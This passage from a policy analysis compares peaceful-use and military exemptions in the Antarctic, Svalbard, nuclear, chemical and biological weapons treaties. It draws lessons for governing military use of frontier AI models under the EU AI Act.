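Some of these fears seem exaggerated. The Lowy Institute argues that Qinling would be an inefficient place to eavesdrop on Australia, because many countries are closer and Chinese satellites already pass overhead. It accepts that a ground station there would slightly improve the accuracy of China's maritime reconnaissance satellites, but considers such equipment lawful because research and logistics need it too. BeiDou also depends less on Antarctica now that China has stations in Africa and South America, according to another Lowy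 Institute article.

The complaint is also awkward for the countries making it. Strategic Analysis Australia's *Why we should pay attention to China's Antarctic moves* cites an expert who says the American, European and Russian navigation systems also rely on Antarctic ground stations. If a receiver breaches Article I because an army benefits from its data, the United States is probably in breach too.

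Inspections don't seem to have settled any of these complaints. The Americans inspected the Qinling site in 2020 and found nothing military, but the ground station was only planned at that point, and the warning about it came three years later. The 2026 inspection included Zhongshan, and that April The Soufan Center (2026) still listed potential signals intelligence among the reasons for China's growing activity in Antarctica.

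Better inspections would help only a little. Inspectors can search an entire station without learning who uses its data in Beijing. Su regards military use of research results as a possible loophole, doubts that the treaty forbids it, and notes that inspections had never examined the intent behind research. Inspectors might confirm Gray's allegation about undeclared soldiers if they could identify the soldiers. But soldiers are allowed to work at research stations, so this would prove that China had broken its duty to give notice, not necessarily that it had broken the military ban.

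CSIS suggests asking states to declare more dual-use equipment, such as telescopes and satellite infrastructure, and then checking those declarations on site. That would at least show which equipment each state has.

### Article 9 and the satellite station on Svalbard

Svalbard is a group of islands between mainland Norway and the North Pole. The 1920 Svalbard Treaty recognises Norway's sovereignty over them and gives citizens of the other parties equal rights to fish, hunt and do business there. Under Article 9, Norway may not build fortifications or allow any naval base, and the islands "may never be used for warlike purposes". The treaty does not define that phrase or give other parties a right of inspection.

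Article 9 did not keep Svalbard out of the Second World War. Both sides wanted its weather reports, which helped them plan Arctic operations. Germany set up secret weather stations, and in September 1943 German warships shelled the settlements of Longyearbyen and Barentsburg.

The main dispute today is also about data. SvalSat, a commercial ground station near Longyearbyen, is so far north that it can contact a satellite in polar orbit on every pass. Russia, which treats Svalbard as demilitarised, complains that Western armed forces benefit from the station's data and that Norway is gradually militarising the islands. In March 2025 it summoned Norway's ambassador over the alleged militarisation. Norway denies breaching the treaty. It reads Article 9 as banning bases, fortifications and warlike use but allowing other military activity, and its naval and coast guard ships visit the islands.

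Norway's reading fits the text better, because the drafters banned particular installations and warlike use when they could have banned "any measures of a military nature". But SvalSat may still not comply, because a satellite image that helps an air force choose a target arguably serves a warlike purpose.

Norwegian regulations deal with this by controlling the satellite station. Its operator needs a licence from the national communications authority, which supervises it, and may not use the station for specifically military purposes. A regulator can check which satellites the station contacts. It is much harder to track a weather map or radar image after the satellite's owner has sold it, and an army can buy the same images as a shipping company. The rule can therefore keep out a dedicated spy satellite but probably can't prevent military use of commercial data.

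Russia has to take Norway's word for all this, because Norway is both the supervisor and the state Russia accuses. Russia's 2026 Arctic strategy calls for developing Russian settlements and infrastructure on Svalbard, according to *Vladimir Putin Svalbard Arctic Strategy* (Santos, 2026). If that included new antennas, the positions could reverse, and Norway would have to determine their purpose.

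A station's owner can also turn a customer away. CSIS's *Frozen Frontiers* reports that in 2020 the Swedish Space Corporation decided not to renew its contracts with China at a ground station in northern Sweden because it feared military use. The company did not have to prove that any such use had taken place.

### Why navies ignore the same words at sea

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also reserves the high seas for peaceful purposes, but navies still exercise, patrol and test weapons there. Su thinks "peaceful purposes" has almost no substantial meaning at sea, where states mostly take "peaceful" to mean "non-aggressive".

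Article VI of the Antarctic Treaty applies the treaty's rules to land and ice shelves south of 60° South but preserves every state's rights on the high seas in that area. A military exercise that would breach the treaty on an ice shelf could therefore be lawful in open water nearby.

The seabed negotiations help to explain why. In 1969 the Soviet Union proposed banning all military uses of the seabed and opening installations there to inspection. The United States would accept only a ban on nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, arguing that full demilitarisation could leave some states unable to defend themselves. Dore's *International Law and the Preservation of the Ocean Space and Outer Space* (1982) describes how the two agreed that October on the narrower ban, which became the basis of the 1971 Seabed Treaty. Submarines were becoming more attractive for carrying nuclear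 missiles, because an enemy could not destroy them all in a first strike. Neither proposal would have restricted submarines moving freely through the water.

| Place | Specific military bans | Inspection by other states | Military value | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica | Bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests, nuclear explosions | Yes | Low | No known breach; disputes over data |
| Svalbard | Naval bases, fortifications | No | Considerable | Fighting in 1940s; disputes over data |
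| High seas | None in the peaceful-purposes rule | No | Very high | Navies operate freely |
| Seabed | Weapons of mass destruction | Limited | High | Narrow ban, wide freedom |

### What an AI instrument could copy

Low military value probably best explains how well the limits held. States accepted strict rules where they had little to lose but refused them at sea, where they had much to lose. The Soviet Union's different attitudes to inspection support this explanation, as does the fighting over Svalbard's weather data, which began once the islands became useful. Antarctica's limits also had the backing of seven countries whose territorial claims the treaty froze. According to CSIS, these countries insisted on the military and nuclear bans so that nobody could threaten their homelands from land they claimed but could not control.

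The wording and the inspections still matter, but it is hard to say how much, because states accepted all three together. The list of banned activities makes a flagrant breach easy to recognise. Inspections let rivals check for breaches without relying on each other's word, but neither the list nor the inspections have done much about dual-use equipment.

An AI instrument cannot have the advantage of low military value, as the Pentagon's contracts with frontier developers show.

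The EU AI Act's military clause could easily have listed examples, though drafters would need to write them differently from those in Article I of the Antarctic Treaty. An open-ended list strengthens Article I because the article imposes a ban, but an open-ended list of defence purposes would widen the exemption the EU clause creates. A closed list would work better, for example one that included targeting and battlefield intelligence but left out payroll and ordinary recruitment.

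Some inspection is also possible, most easily at the supplier. Norway's supervision of SvalSat is a closer precedent than Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty, because it puts duties on a company that serves many customers and does not require access to any foreign army. A regulator could examine how a developer trained and tested a model before selling it to a ministry. The regulator would face the same problem as Norway once the model was on a classified network.

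## Peaceful-use exemptions in nuclear treaties

Inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium, so nuclear material is much easier to track than the satellite data in dispute on Svalbard. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, relies on such tracking. Among its members, only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may have nuclear weapons. The others must accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounts and inspections to check that nobody diverts material from peaceful use to weapons.

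Nuclear rules have left room for activities that are military or closely resemble military ones. India set off a nuclear device in 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. The United States and the Soviet Union together carried out about 150 explosions under the same label. Countries without nuclear weapons are also allowed to remove uranium from safeguards to fuel submarines, though none has done so yet.

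### India's 1974 test

In April 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, as development aid. *CIRUS Reactor* (1956) summarises the agreement, which limited the reactor to peaceful purposes. The United States sold India heavy water for the reactor. According to a State Department telegram (1970), that contract covered "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". Neither pledge mentioned explosions. The reactor's uranium fuel produced plutonium as the reactor ran, and a chemical plant can separate that plutonium for use in a bomb.

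Canada set out the checks in a confidential letter to Prime Minister Nehru in February 1960, which the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) describes. India's atomic energy commission would inspect itself, keep the records and audit the fuel once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but then the two countries would write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from up to 100 Canadian fuel elements. Because Indian elements would go into the same reactor, nobody could tell which plutonium came from the Canadian fuel. Under the letter, only the quantity would matter, so India could offer to sell Canada as much plutonium as the Canadian fuel had produced.

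After reading the letter, an American official told the Canadian diplomat who had brought it that he thought Canada had no safeguards. The diplomat privately agreed that the safeguards were weak. He explained that Canada had feared India would otherwise finish the reactor alone with Indian fuel, and that a failure would damage Canada's prestige. Canada had committed to the project before negotiating the safeguards, so it had little left to bargain with.

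India exploded a nuclear device more than 100 metres underground on 18 May 1974. Schneider's *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* records the explanation that India's foreign secretary, Kewal Singh, gave the American chargé d'affaires two hours later. Singh said that India wanted to keep up with the technology for uses such as mining and earth-moving and remained completely opposed to military uses. On this view, India had kept its pledges because the explosion's purpose was peaceful. India was also not a party to the NPT, which Singh said it had refused to sign because the treaty discriminated against countries without nuclear weapons.

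Canada and the United States thought that no nuclear explosion could count as peaceful under these agreements, whatever its purpose. In a 1970 telegram, the State Department called the technology of peaceful explosives "indistinguishable from that of nuclear weapons". The United States told India that year that it would not accept the use of CIRUS plutonium in a peaceful explosive, and Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau gave a similar warning in 1971. India rejected this interpretation. Schneider (1974), in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, reviewed what Indian officials had said about their plans and found "no dissimulation", since they had openly said they were studying peaceful explosions.

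India's reading of the pledges was defensible. Both superpowers had peaceful explosion programmes at the time, and a supplier cannot add a term to a 1956 agreement by announcing it 14 years later. But later evidence has weakened India's claim that its purpose was peaceful. India never used a nuclear explosion for mining. Raja Ramanna, who helped lead the work on the device, said in 1997 that it had been a bomb. According to Dawn, the arms control expert Joseph Cirincione said India now admits it tested a weapon design.

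### How the suppliers responded

The United States barely reacted in public. Three days after India's nuclear explosion, it told the Geneva disarmament talks that it had always opposed nuclear proliferation, but it did not accuse India of breaking a promise, according to the statement reprinted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger privately told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had also been "lousy", according to a summary of the *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Indian Nuclear Explosion'* (1974).

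A Canadian minister later told parliament that Canada had immediately suspended nuclear cooperation with India after India's nuclear test, asked it to accept stricter safeguards, and ended the cooperation when it refused (openparliament.ca). The United States and Canada also threatened to withhold nuclear technology from countries that had not ratified the NPT. O'Mahoney (2020) argues that these threats help explain why Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified it within about two years of the test.

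The main nuclear supplier countries began meeting in London in 1975, and their meetings led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France took part although it was outside the NPT. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), French participation made the group possible but also pushed its guidelines towards the lowest common denominator.

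The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, published in 1978, removed the ambiguity India had relied on by making buyers promise not to use what they bought for any nuclear explosive, even one they called peaceful. An earlier exporters' group, the Zangger Committee, already required a similar promise, along with IAEA safeguards and the same conditions on any re-export, according to the NSG's *Why was the NSG created?*. The new guidelines also covered technology for enriching uranium and separating plutonium, the two ways to make material for a bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

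The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *What are the NSG Guidelines?* says that members did not meet regularly between 1978 and 1991. Suppliers also could not undo what they had already sold. The CIRUS reactor kept running until 2010, according to the National Security Archive. India tested more nuclear weapons in 1998, and ten years later the suppliers exempted it from their main condition, that a buyer put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. The cutoff slowed India's civilian nuclear industry for three decades but did not stop India from building an arsenal.

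### Peaceful nuclear explosions

India could call its test peaceful partly because the nuclear powers had already made peaceful nuclear explosions a legitimate category. Article V of the NPT promises members without nuclear weapons the "potential benefits" of such explosions. A nuclear power would supply them under international observation, at a price that excluded the cost of research, though no country ever received one under Article V. Article II forbids the same members to make or acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", so a member could ask the United States to blast out a harbour but could not build the explosive itself.

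The two superpowers used the category at home:

| | United States (Project Plowshare) | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1961–1973 | 1965–1988 |
| Explosions | 27 | More than 120 |
| Main uses tried | Excavation, releasing natural gas from rock | Seismic surveys, oil and gas, underground storage, excavation |

The largest American excavation test, Sedan in 1962, left a crater almost 400 metres wide in the Nevada desert and spread fallout over several states. Explosions in New Mexico and Colorado released natural gas, but it was slightly radioactive and nobody would buy it. The Soviet programme had more practical success. In 1966, engineers used a nuclear explosion to seal a gas well in Uzbekistan that had been burning for almost three years. But even in the Soviet programme, ordinary methods were usually cheaper and left no contamination.

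Governments restricted peaceful nuclear explosions in stages. The 1963 test-ban treaty prohibits weapons tests "or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Either side could have got round the limit by calling a larger test peaceful, so in 1976 they signed a second treaty that applied the same limit to individual peaceful explosions. Argentina and Brazil had long claimed a right to peaceful explosions, but gave it up in a 1991 agreement in which they accepted that there was no technical way to tell a peaceful device from a military one.

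The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 reuses the phrase "any other nuclear explosion" and applies it everywhere. China had wanted an exception for peaceful explosions but settled for a review clause. Ten years after the treaty takes effect, members may consider allowing them, but only by consensus and only through an amendment that rules out any military benefit. The treaty has never entered into force, so the ten years have not begun. Still, no state has announced a peaceful nuclear explosion since 1988, probably as much because the projects were disappointing as because of the law.

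The ban was workable because it applied to an event, whatever its purpose. A seismometer can detect an underground explosion but can't show why somebody set it off. The US state laws on frontier AI similarly define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, which is the same whoever buys the model. But their exception for lawful federal activity makes the rules depend on who uses the model and why.

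### How a state withdraws uranium for a submarine

Naval propulsion is different because nobody claims it is peaceful. The NPT bans nuclear explosives and requires safeguards on material in peaceful activities. Mayhew (2023) explains in *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* that countries without nuclear weapons may fuel a submarine's reactor because it is neither an explosive nor a peaceful activity.

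Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements under the NPT, sets out how a state can withdraw material for this purpose:

1. The state tells the IAEA what it plans to do. It must make clear that the plan breaks no earlier promise to use the material only peacefully, and that it will not use the material in nuclear weapons or other explosives while safeguards are off.
2. The state and the IAEA agree on an arrangement that says, as far as possible, for how long or in what circumstances safeguards will not apply.
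3. While the material is outside safeguards, the state keeps the IAEA informed of its total quantity and composition, and of any exports.
4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement's timing, procedures and reporting, but it does not approve the submarine or see classified information about it. Even so, the procedure is much stricter than a general military exclusion. If India had been an NPT member with this kind of agreement, it could not have moved CIRUS plutonium into a submarine while its pledge to Canada still applied.

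Uranium that a state withdraws from safeguards is still subject to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's other rules, so the state may not make a bomb from it. Spy satellites are likewise still subject to the Outer Space Treaty's other rules.

The drafters deliberately made it hard for other countries to block a withdrawal. The IAEA's director general had first proposed that its Board of Governors, on which 35 countries now sit, should approve each one. The committee that negotiated the model agreement in the early 1970s objected. According to Mayhew, members wanted quick decisions and argued that a country's dislike of an activity the NPT allowed should not be enough to stop it. Mayhew concludes that the director general may consult the Board but does not have to.

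No state had used paragraph 14 by 2023, so nobody knows exactly what an arrangement would contain. The hardest question is what inspectors could check while a submarine was at sea. The reactors Australia plans to buy will run on highly enriched uranium, which is suitable for weapons, and outside estimates put the amount in one such reactor at hundreds of kilograms. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb.

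### Australia, Brazil and South Korea in 2026

Australia is furthest along. Under AUKUS, a 2021 pact, Britain and the United States are helping it acquire conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. Australia and the IAEA held more talks in March 2026, but in June the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna said consultations were continuing. They cover the new facilities and the "material balance area", the zone for which inspectors add up the nuclear material that enters, leaves and remains. The mission said in another statement that the talks also cover designing the facilities to be easier to inspect.

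Brazil is building its own nuclear submarine, the *Álvaro Alberto*. *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that it is 13 years late. Brazil's safeguards agreement also includes Argentina and the two countries' joint inspection agency, ABACC, and uses the term "special procedures" for its version of paragraph 14. In late 2025 Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA were still discussing how to apply these procedures, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*. They do not appear to have reached a final arrangement since.

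South Korea is the newest case. The United States approved South Korea's submarine plan in November 2025, but nobody has settled who will supply the fuel, according to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026). By November 2026, the IAEA Board of Governors had separate agenda items for all three countries, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *IAEA Board of Governors 2026* (2026).

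China mainly objects to letting the IAEA and South Korea decide alone, in technical talks, how the agency will monitor South Korea's submarine fuel. At that November meeting, its ambassador, Li Song, said the Board and all member states should decide this. He called the plan the second transfer of nuclear material for non-peaceful purposes, after AUKUS. The United States answered that the IAEA already has authority to negotiate these arrangements.

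Britain had replied to similar complaints in September on behalf of the AUKUS partners. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) says the NPT's drafters foresaw naval propulsion and that the treaty permits transfers at any level of enrichment if they are not for weapons. It calls the idea that the partners will bypass the Board "categorically false", saying the finished arrangement will go to the Board for "appropriate action".

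The drafting history favours the AUKUS partners on procedure, because the committee considered and rejected the requirement for Board approval that China now wants. China also has a military interest in stopping Australia's submarines, and its own nuclear submarines need no arrangement. Still, "appropriate action" could mean anything from a vote to taking note of a document. Members have good reason to want a say in the first arrangement because, as Mayhew points out, it will be the benchmark for later ones.

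A stronger objection, made by former IAEA official Tariq Rauf, is that taking naval fuel and reactors out of full safeguards creates a two-tier system that breaches the principles of universality and non-discrimination. Australia's partners plan to deliver sealed reactors, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel, so its programme seems unlikely to lead to a bomb. But a country that enriches its own uranium could use the same exemption with fewer such assurances. Iran, for example, told the IAEA in 2018 that it planned to develop naval reactors.

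### What carries over to a model that can be copied

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, draw lessons for AI from nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements, including the need for robust verification and effective enforcement. Verifying and enforcing nuclear rules depends heavily on nuclear material being scarce and physical.

Of the nuclear safeguards, counting carries over least well to AI. Canada and India couldn't tell whose fuel had produced which plutonium, but they could still have agreed on a quantity, because plutonium used in a bomb is missing from the store. If a state has 1,000 kilograms of uranium and withdraws 300 for a submarine, inspectors should find 700. If they find only 650, they know to ask questions. When a company copies a model to a classified network, the original stays on the company's servers, so there is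 no shortfall for inspectors to find.

Nuclear material accounting can miss diversion. According to Schneider's cable, Canada's nuclear regulator thought in 1972 that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. A regulator of AI models would have no material balance to check at all.

A duty to declare exempt uses would carry over to AI much better. An army that relies on the EU AI Act's military exclusion does not have to tell anyone. A rule based on paragraph 14 could require the supplier to report which model it delivered for an exempt use and how that model's safeguards differ from the public version's. It could also require whoever moves the model back to civilian use to report the change. The regulator would not need to know what the army did with the model, just as the IAEA does not need to know where a submarine goes.

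Negotiating each exemption in advance is less realistic. Australia has spent years on an arrangement for submarines it does not expect until the 2030s, while the Pentagon wants frontier models within 30 days of their release. A short notice to a regulator would fit that schedule. The notice would be hard to check without a count, and the poor record of reporting on military personnel in Antarctica suggests that some governments would ignore the requirement. But penalties for false reports could give suppliers a reason to be accurate.

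AI companies have some of the power that nuclear suppliers have to retaliate against misuse. Canada couldn't take the CIRUS reactor back from India, but it could withhold fuel, parts and expertise. A company that runs its model on its own servers has more power than Canada had, because it can cut off a customer at once. If the military has its own copy, the company can only refuse to supply updates and later models. That may still matter while models improve quickly, since an army that keeps an old copy soon falls behind.

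Retaliation also works better when suppliers act together. The Nuclear Suppliers Group made it harder for a buyer to get looser terms by turning to another country. AI companies compete for the same military contracts, so when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could turn to Anthropic's rivals and punish Anthropic. Governments could impose common conditions on exports of AI models, but these would barely restrain the United States or China, which have leading developers at home. Brazil is in a similar position with its submarine because it can enrich its own uranium.

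## Permitted purposes in the chemical and biological weapons conventions

A state that takes uranium out of safeguards for a submarine has to tell the IAEA first. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is stricter because it treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder has a permitted purpose for it. Armies have no separate exemption, so a military programme must also fit one of the listed purposes.

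### How the general purpose criterion works

Lawyers call this a general purpose criterion, a rule that bans a substance for every purpose except those listed as permitted. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, quotes its definition of chemical weapons in *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). Toxic chemicals are chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, and this exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals by acting on life processes.

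Article II permits four kinds of purpose:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful purposes;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not use a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

An air force may keep hydrazine, a poisonous rocket fuel, because it uses the fuel for thrust, not as a poison. A defence laboratory may make a little nerve agent to test gas masks. But a state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, so a laboratory that made 50 tonnes would break the rules even if its only purpose was to test masks.

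The EU AI Act does not apply to an army's system once the army shows that it is exclusively military, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention the army would still need a purpose from the convention's list. *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*, a text from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), reprints Article I, whose prohibitions are worded "never under any circumstances" and include "any military preparations to use" chemical weapons.

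### The example of chlorine

Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, and factories use it to make PVC. The German army also released it at Ypres in 1915. No government could ban chlorine outright, and it is not on the convention's lists of specially controlled chemicals, but the general purpose criterion still covers it. A waterworks may store 20 tonnes of chlorine, but even one cylinder of it becomes a chemical weapon if a soldier puts it into a bomb.

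Syria joined the convention in 2013. In 2018 the OPCW's members set up a team to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks there, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. In 2023 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. The members had already suspended Syria's voting rights over repeated chemical attacks, the first such suspension in the organisation's history (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*).

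The criterion made these attacks unlawful even though chlorine is not a listed chemical, but it did not prevent them. Routine inspections cover much less than the ban. They concentrate on listed chemicals and certain plants that make organic chemicals, and companies do not have to declare their chlorine.

### The law enforcement exception

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas on a crowd but bans its use as a method of warfare. This is almost the reverse of the EU AI Act, which regulates police use of AI and exempts military use. Because police use of tear gas is allowed, states lawfully keep stocks of a chemical their armies may not fight with. *Development and use of riot control agents* (Crowley and Dando, 2025) reports that three OPCW missions to Ukraine recorded evidence of repeated tear gas use, including grenades that drones dropped on Ukrainian positions. The OPCW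 did not say who was responsible. Ukraine accuses Russia, which denies it and accuses Ukraine of similar attacks.

The harder dispute was about stronger drugs. In October 2002, armed Chechen separatists held about 900 hostages in a Moscow theatre. On 26 October, Russian special forces filled the building with a secret chemical, probably derivatives of the anaesthetic fentanyl, then stormed it and shot all the hostage-takers. *Central Nervous System-Acting Chemical Agent (CNSAC) Weapons* (Crowley and Dando, 2024) reports that the chemical killed more than 120 hostages and left many others with lasting health problems.

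The convention's wording gave Russia an arguable defence. It permits law enforcement "including" riot control, which suggests that police may use some toxic chemicals other than tear gas. Critics answered that the types and quantities of chemical must still suit the purpose. Tear gas irritates people and soon wears off, whereas an anaesthetic can stop them breathing. In a theatre, the dose that quickly knocks out a gunman in the back row may kill a hostage near the vent. The British Medical Association concluded in 2007 that no drug could incapacitate people in such a situation without a risk of death.

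Switzerland first formally raised the issue with the other parties in 2008, and Australia and the United States later joined it. In 2018 the OPCW's scientific advisers reported that drugs acting on the central nervous system can have a "very low safety margin" as aerosols. Russia replied that year that the convention did not regulate their use in law enforcement. That argument was much weaker than the one about the word "including", because the convention covers every toxic chemical and its test of types and quantities applies to police as well.

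### The 2021 decision

On 1 December 2021 the parties decided that using these drugs as aerosols is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The vote was 85 in favour and 10 against, with 33 abstentions (Jakob, *Chemical arms control and disarmament*). Such decisions need a two-thirds majority (Quinn, *OPCW*, 2021). Abstentions evidently do not count, since the decision would otherwise have fallen one vote short.

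China, Iran and Russia were among the states that voted against. Opponents said the decision amended the convention without following the amendment procedure. According to TASS, Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, also complained that the decision named no chemicals, although about 10,000 substances of this kind are used in farming, medicine and other fields. The missing list is a fair criticism, but the decision does not threaten farming or medicine, because it restricts one way of using the drugs and leaves other permitted purposes alone.

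It is unclear whether the decision binds the states that rejected it. Crowley and Dando say it binds every party. South Korea, which co-sponsored it, told the conference that it created no obligations and only recorded a common understanding. If the decision correctly interprets the original ban, it doesn't need to create any. But a later agreement is the best guide to a treaty's meaning when all the parties share it, and ten parties openly rejected this one.

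Crowley and Dando also list several gaps in the decision. It does not define drugs "acting on the central nervous system". It does not address chemicals that affect other parts of the body, or darts and gases that are not aerosols. A general-purpose air blower might fall outside the text on weapons "specifically designed" to cause harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross warned at the time that nobody should take these omissions as permission. Four years later Crowley and Dando were still asking the OPCW for a definition and an indicative list.

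Another reason the United States wanted the exception narrowed was that it suspected some countries of using the exception to hide work on offensive weapons, according to a news agency report in LatestLY.

### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, was the first of the two conventions to use a general purpose criterion. It bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work includes vaccines, and protective work includes masks and detectors. The convention sets no maximum amount for either purpose and created no inspectorate.

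The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation, which made medicines and vaccines but also developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later said that one plant in Kazakhstan could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in a wartime production run.

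The civilian cover worked because vaccine makers also grow dangerous germs in large tanks. The West learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. American and British officials visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and their hosts described the work as defensive. The visitors did not believe this, but the convention had no procedure for settling the matter. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992.

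Wasil and colleagues see the case as a warning about relying on states to report on themselves. It also shows the limits of a general purpose criterion. The rule was clear enough, since no peaceful purpose could justify 300 tonnes of anthrax, but nobody had the right to inspect the tanks.

### The American biodefence projects

In September 2001 The New York Times revealed three secret American projects, all of which officials called defensive. In one, the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to see how well it would spread an agent. In another, the Pentagon assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment to find out whether terrorists could do the same. The factory produced only a harmless anthrax substitute. In the third, the Pentagon planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had genetically modified, to check whether the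 American vaccine worked against it.

The factory is fairly easy to defend, since it made no weapons agent and tested a plausible threat. The vaccine research also had a protective purpose, though it would have meant making a more dangerous germ. The bomblet is the hardest to justify. The permitted purposes apply to germs and toxins, but a separate clause bans equipment designed to deliver them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict" and makes no exception for defence. The government could reasonably reply that it designed its copy for laboratory use, not for war, but any state could make the same claim about a real prototype.

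The United States had not mentioned these projects in the annual declarations in which parties are supposed to describe their biodefence work, so other governments had no chance to ask about the projects' purpose until a newspaper reported on them.

### Why the verification protocol failed

Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare certain facilities, including some used for biodefence, and accept visits to them. It would also have let any party request an investigation of a suspected breach.

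The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the visits would rarely catch cheats, because legitimate laboratories use much the same equipment as weapons laboratories, and that they could expose the secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies. Biopreparat shows that the first argument was serious, though the visits might still have made cheating harder and more expensive. After the newspaper revelations six weeks later, some critics suspected that the government had mainly wanted to protect its own projects, but there is no clear evidence that this motive decided the matter.

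Serious talks on verification resumed only after 2022, when the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of August delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the group's draft report, formally or informally. But they have not agreed on how to verify compliance, and the draft would set up another group to discuss it. In August the United States was still questioning references to "legally-binding" measures.

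The working group decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. Agreement on individual paragraphs lapses if the group fails to agree on the whole report. Its last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding".

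### Who has to justify what

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention | EU AI Act's military exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must justify a use | Whoever has the chemical | Whoever has the germ or toxin | Nobody, if the use is exclusively military |
| Limit on amounts | Must suit the purpose; one-tonne cap on the most dangerous chemicals | Must suit the purpose | None |
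| Who inspects | The OPCW | Nobody routinely | No one, for exempt uses |
| How to narrow an exception | Two-thirds vote on interpretation, or amendment | Consensus at a review conference, or amendment | New legislation or a court ruling |

In practice the burden of justification is lighter than it appears in the table. An accused state can assert a permitted purpose, and its accusers then have to persuade everyone else that it is lying. OPCW inspectors make that easier under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because a party can request a challenge inspection of another at short notice and the inspected state cannot refuse. But no party requested one in the convention's first 25 years, probably because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

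Majority voting also helped. Ten opponents could not block the 2021 decision on aerosols, whereas a single government can stop the talks on biological weapons. But a state that loses the vote may refuse to accept the result, as Russia did.

### What an AI rule would say

An AI rule built on a general purpose criterion would cover armed forces by default. It might prohibit anyone from supplying or using a frontier model with reduced safeguards except for a listed purpose, and only as far as that purpose requires. If military medicine were listed, a developer could train a variant to answer medics' questions about blast wounds, but could not also remove the filter on instructions for making pathogens, because medics do not need those instructions.

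However, governments would have to agree on the list of permitted purposes. The main purpose the Chemical Weapons Convention leaves out is poisoning people in war, which nearly every state had decided it could do without. Governments have not given up military AI, and the most powerful ones are buying as much as they can. They would probably insist on adding "national defence" to the list, and the rule would then exempt about as much as the EU AI Act does now.

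A narrower rule could avoid this problem by covering only purposes that states have already renounced, such as making chemical or biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to help anyone make chemical weapons, including their own armies. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality", and the slow talks in Geneva give that view some support. But a government could put the narrower rule into its own law without a treaty.

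Enforcing it would still be difficult because regulators cannot account for models as they do for uranium. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI also lacks verification methods that can detect harmful outcomes in advance.

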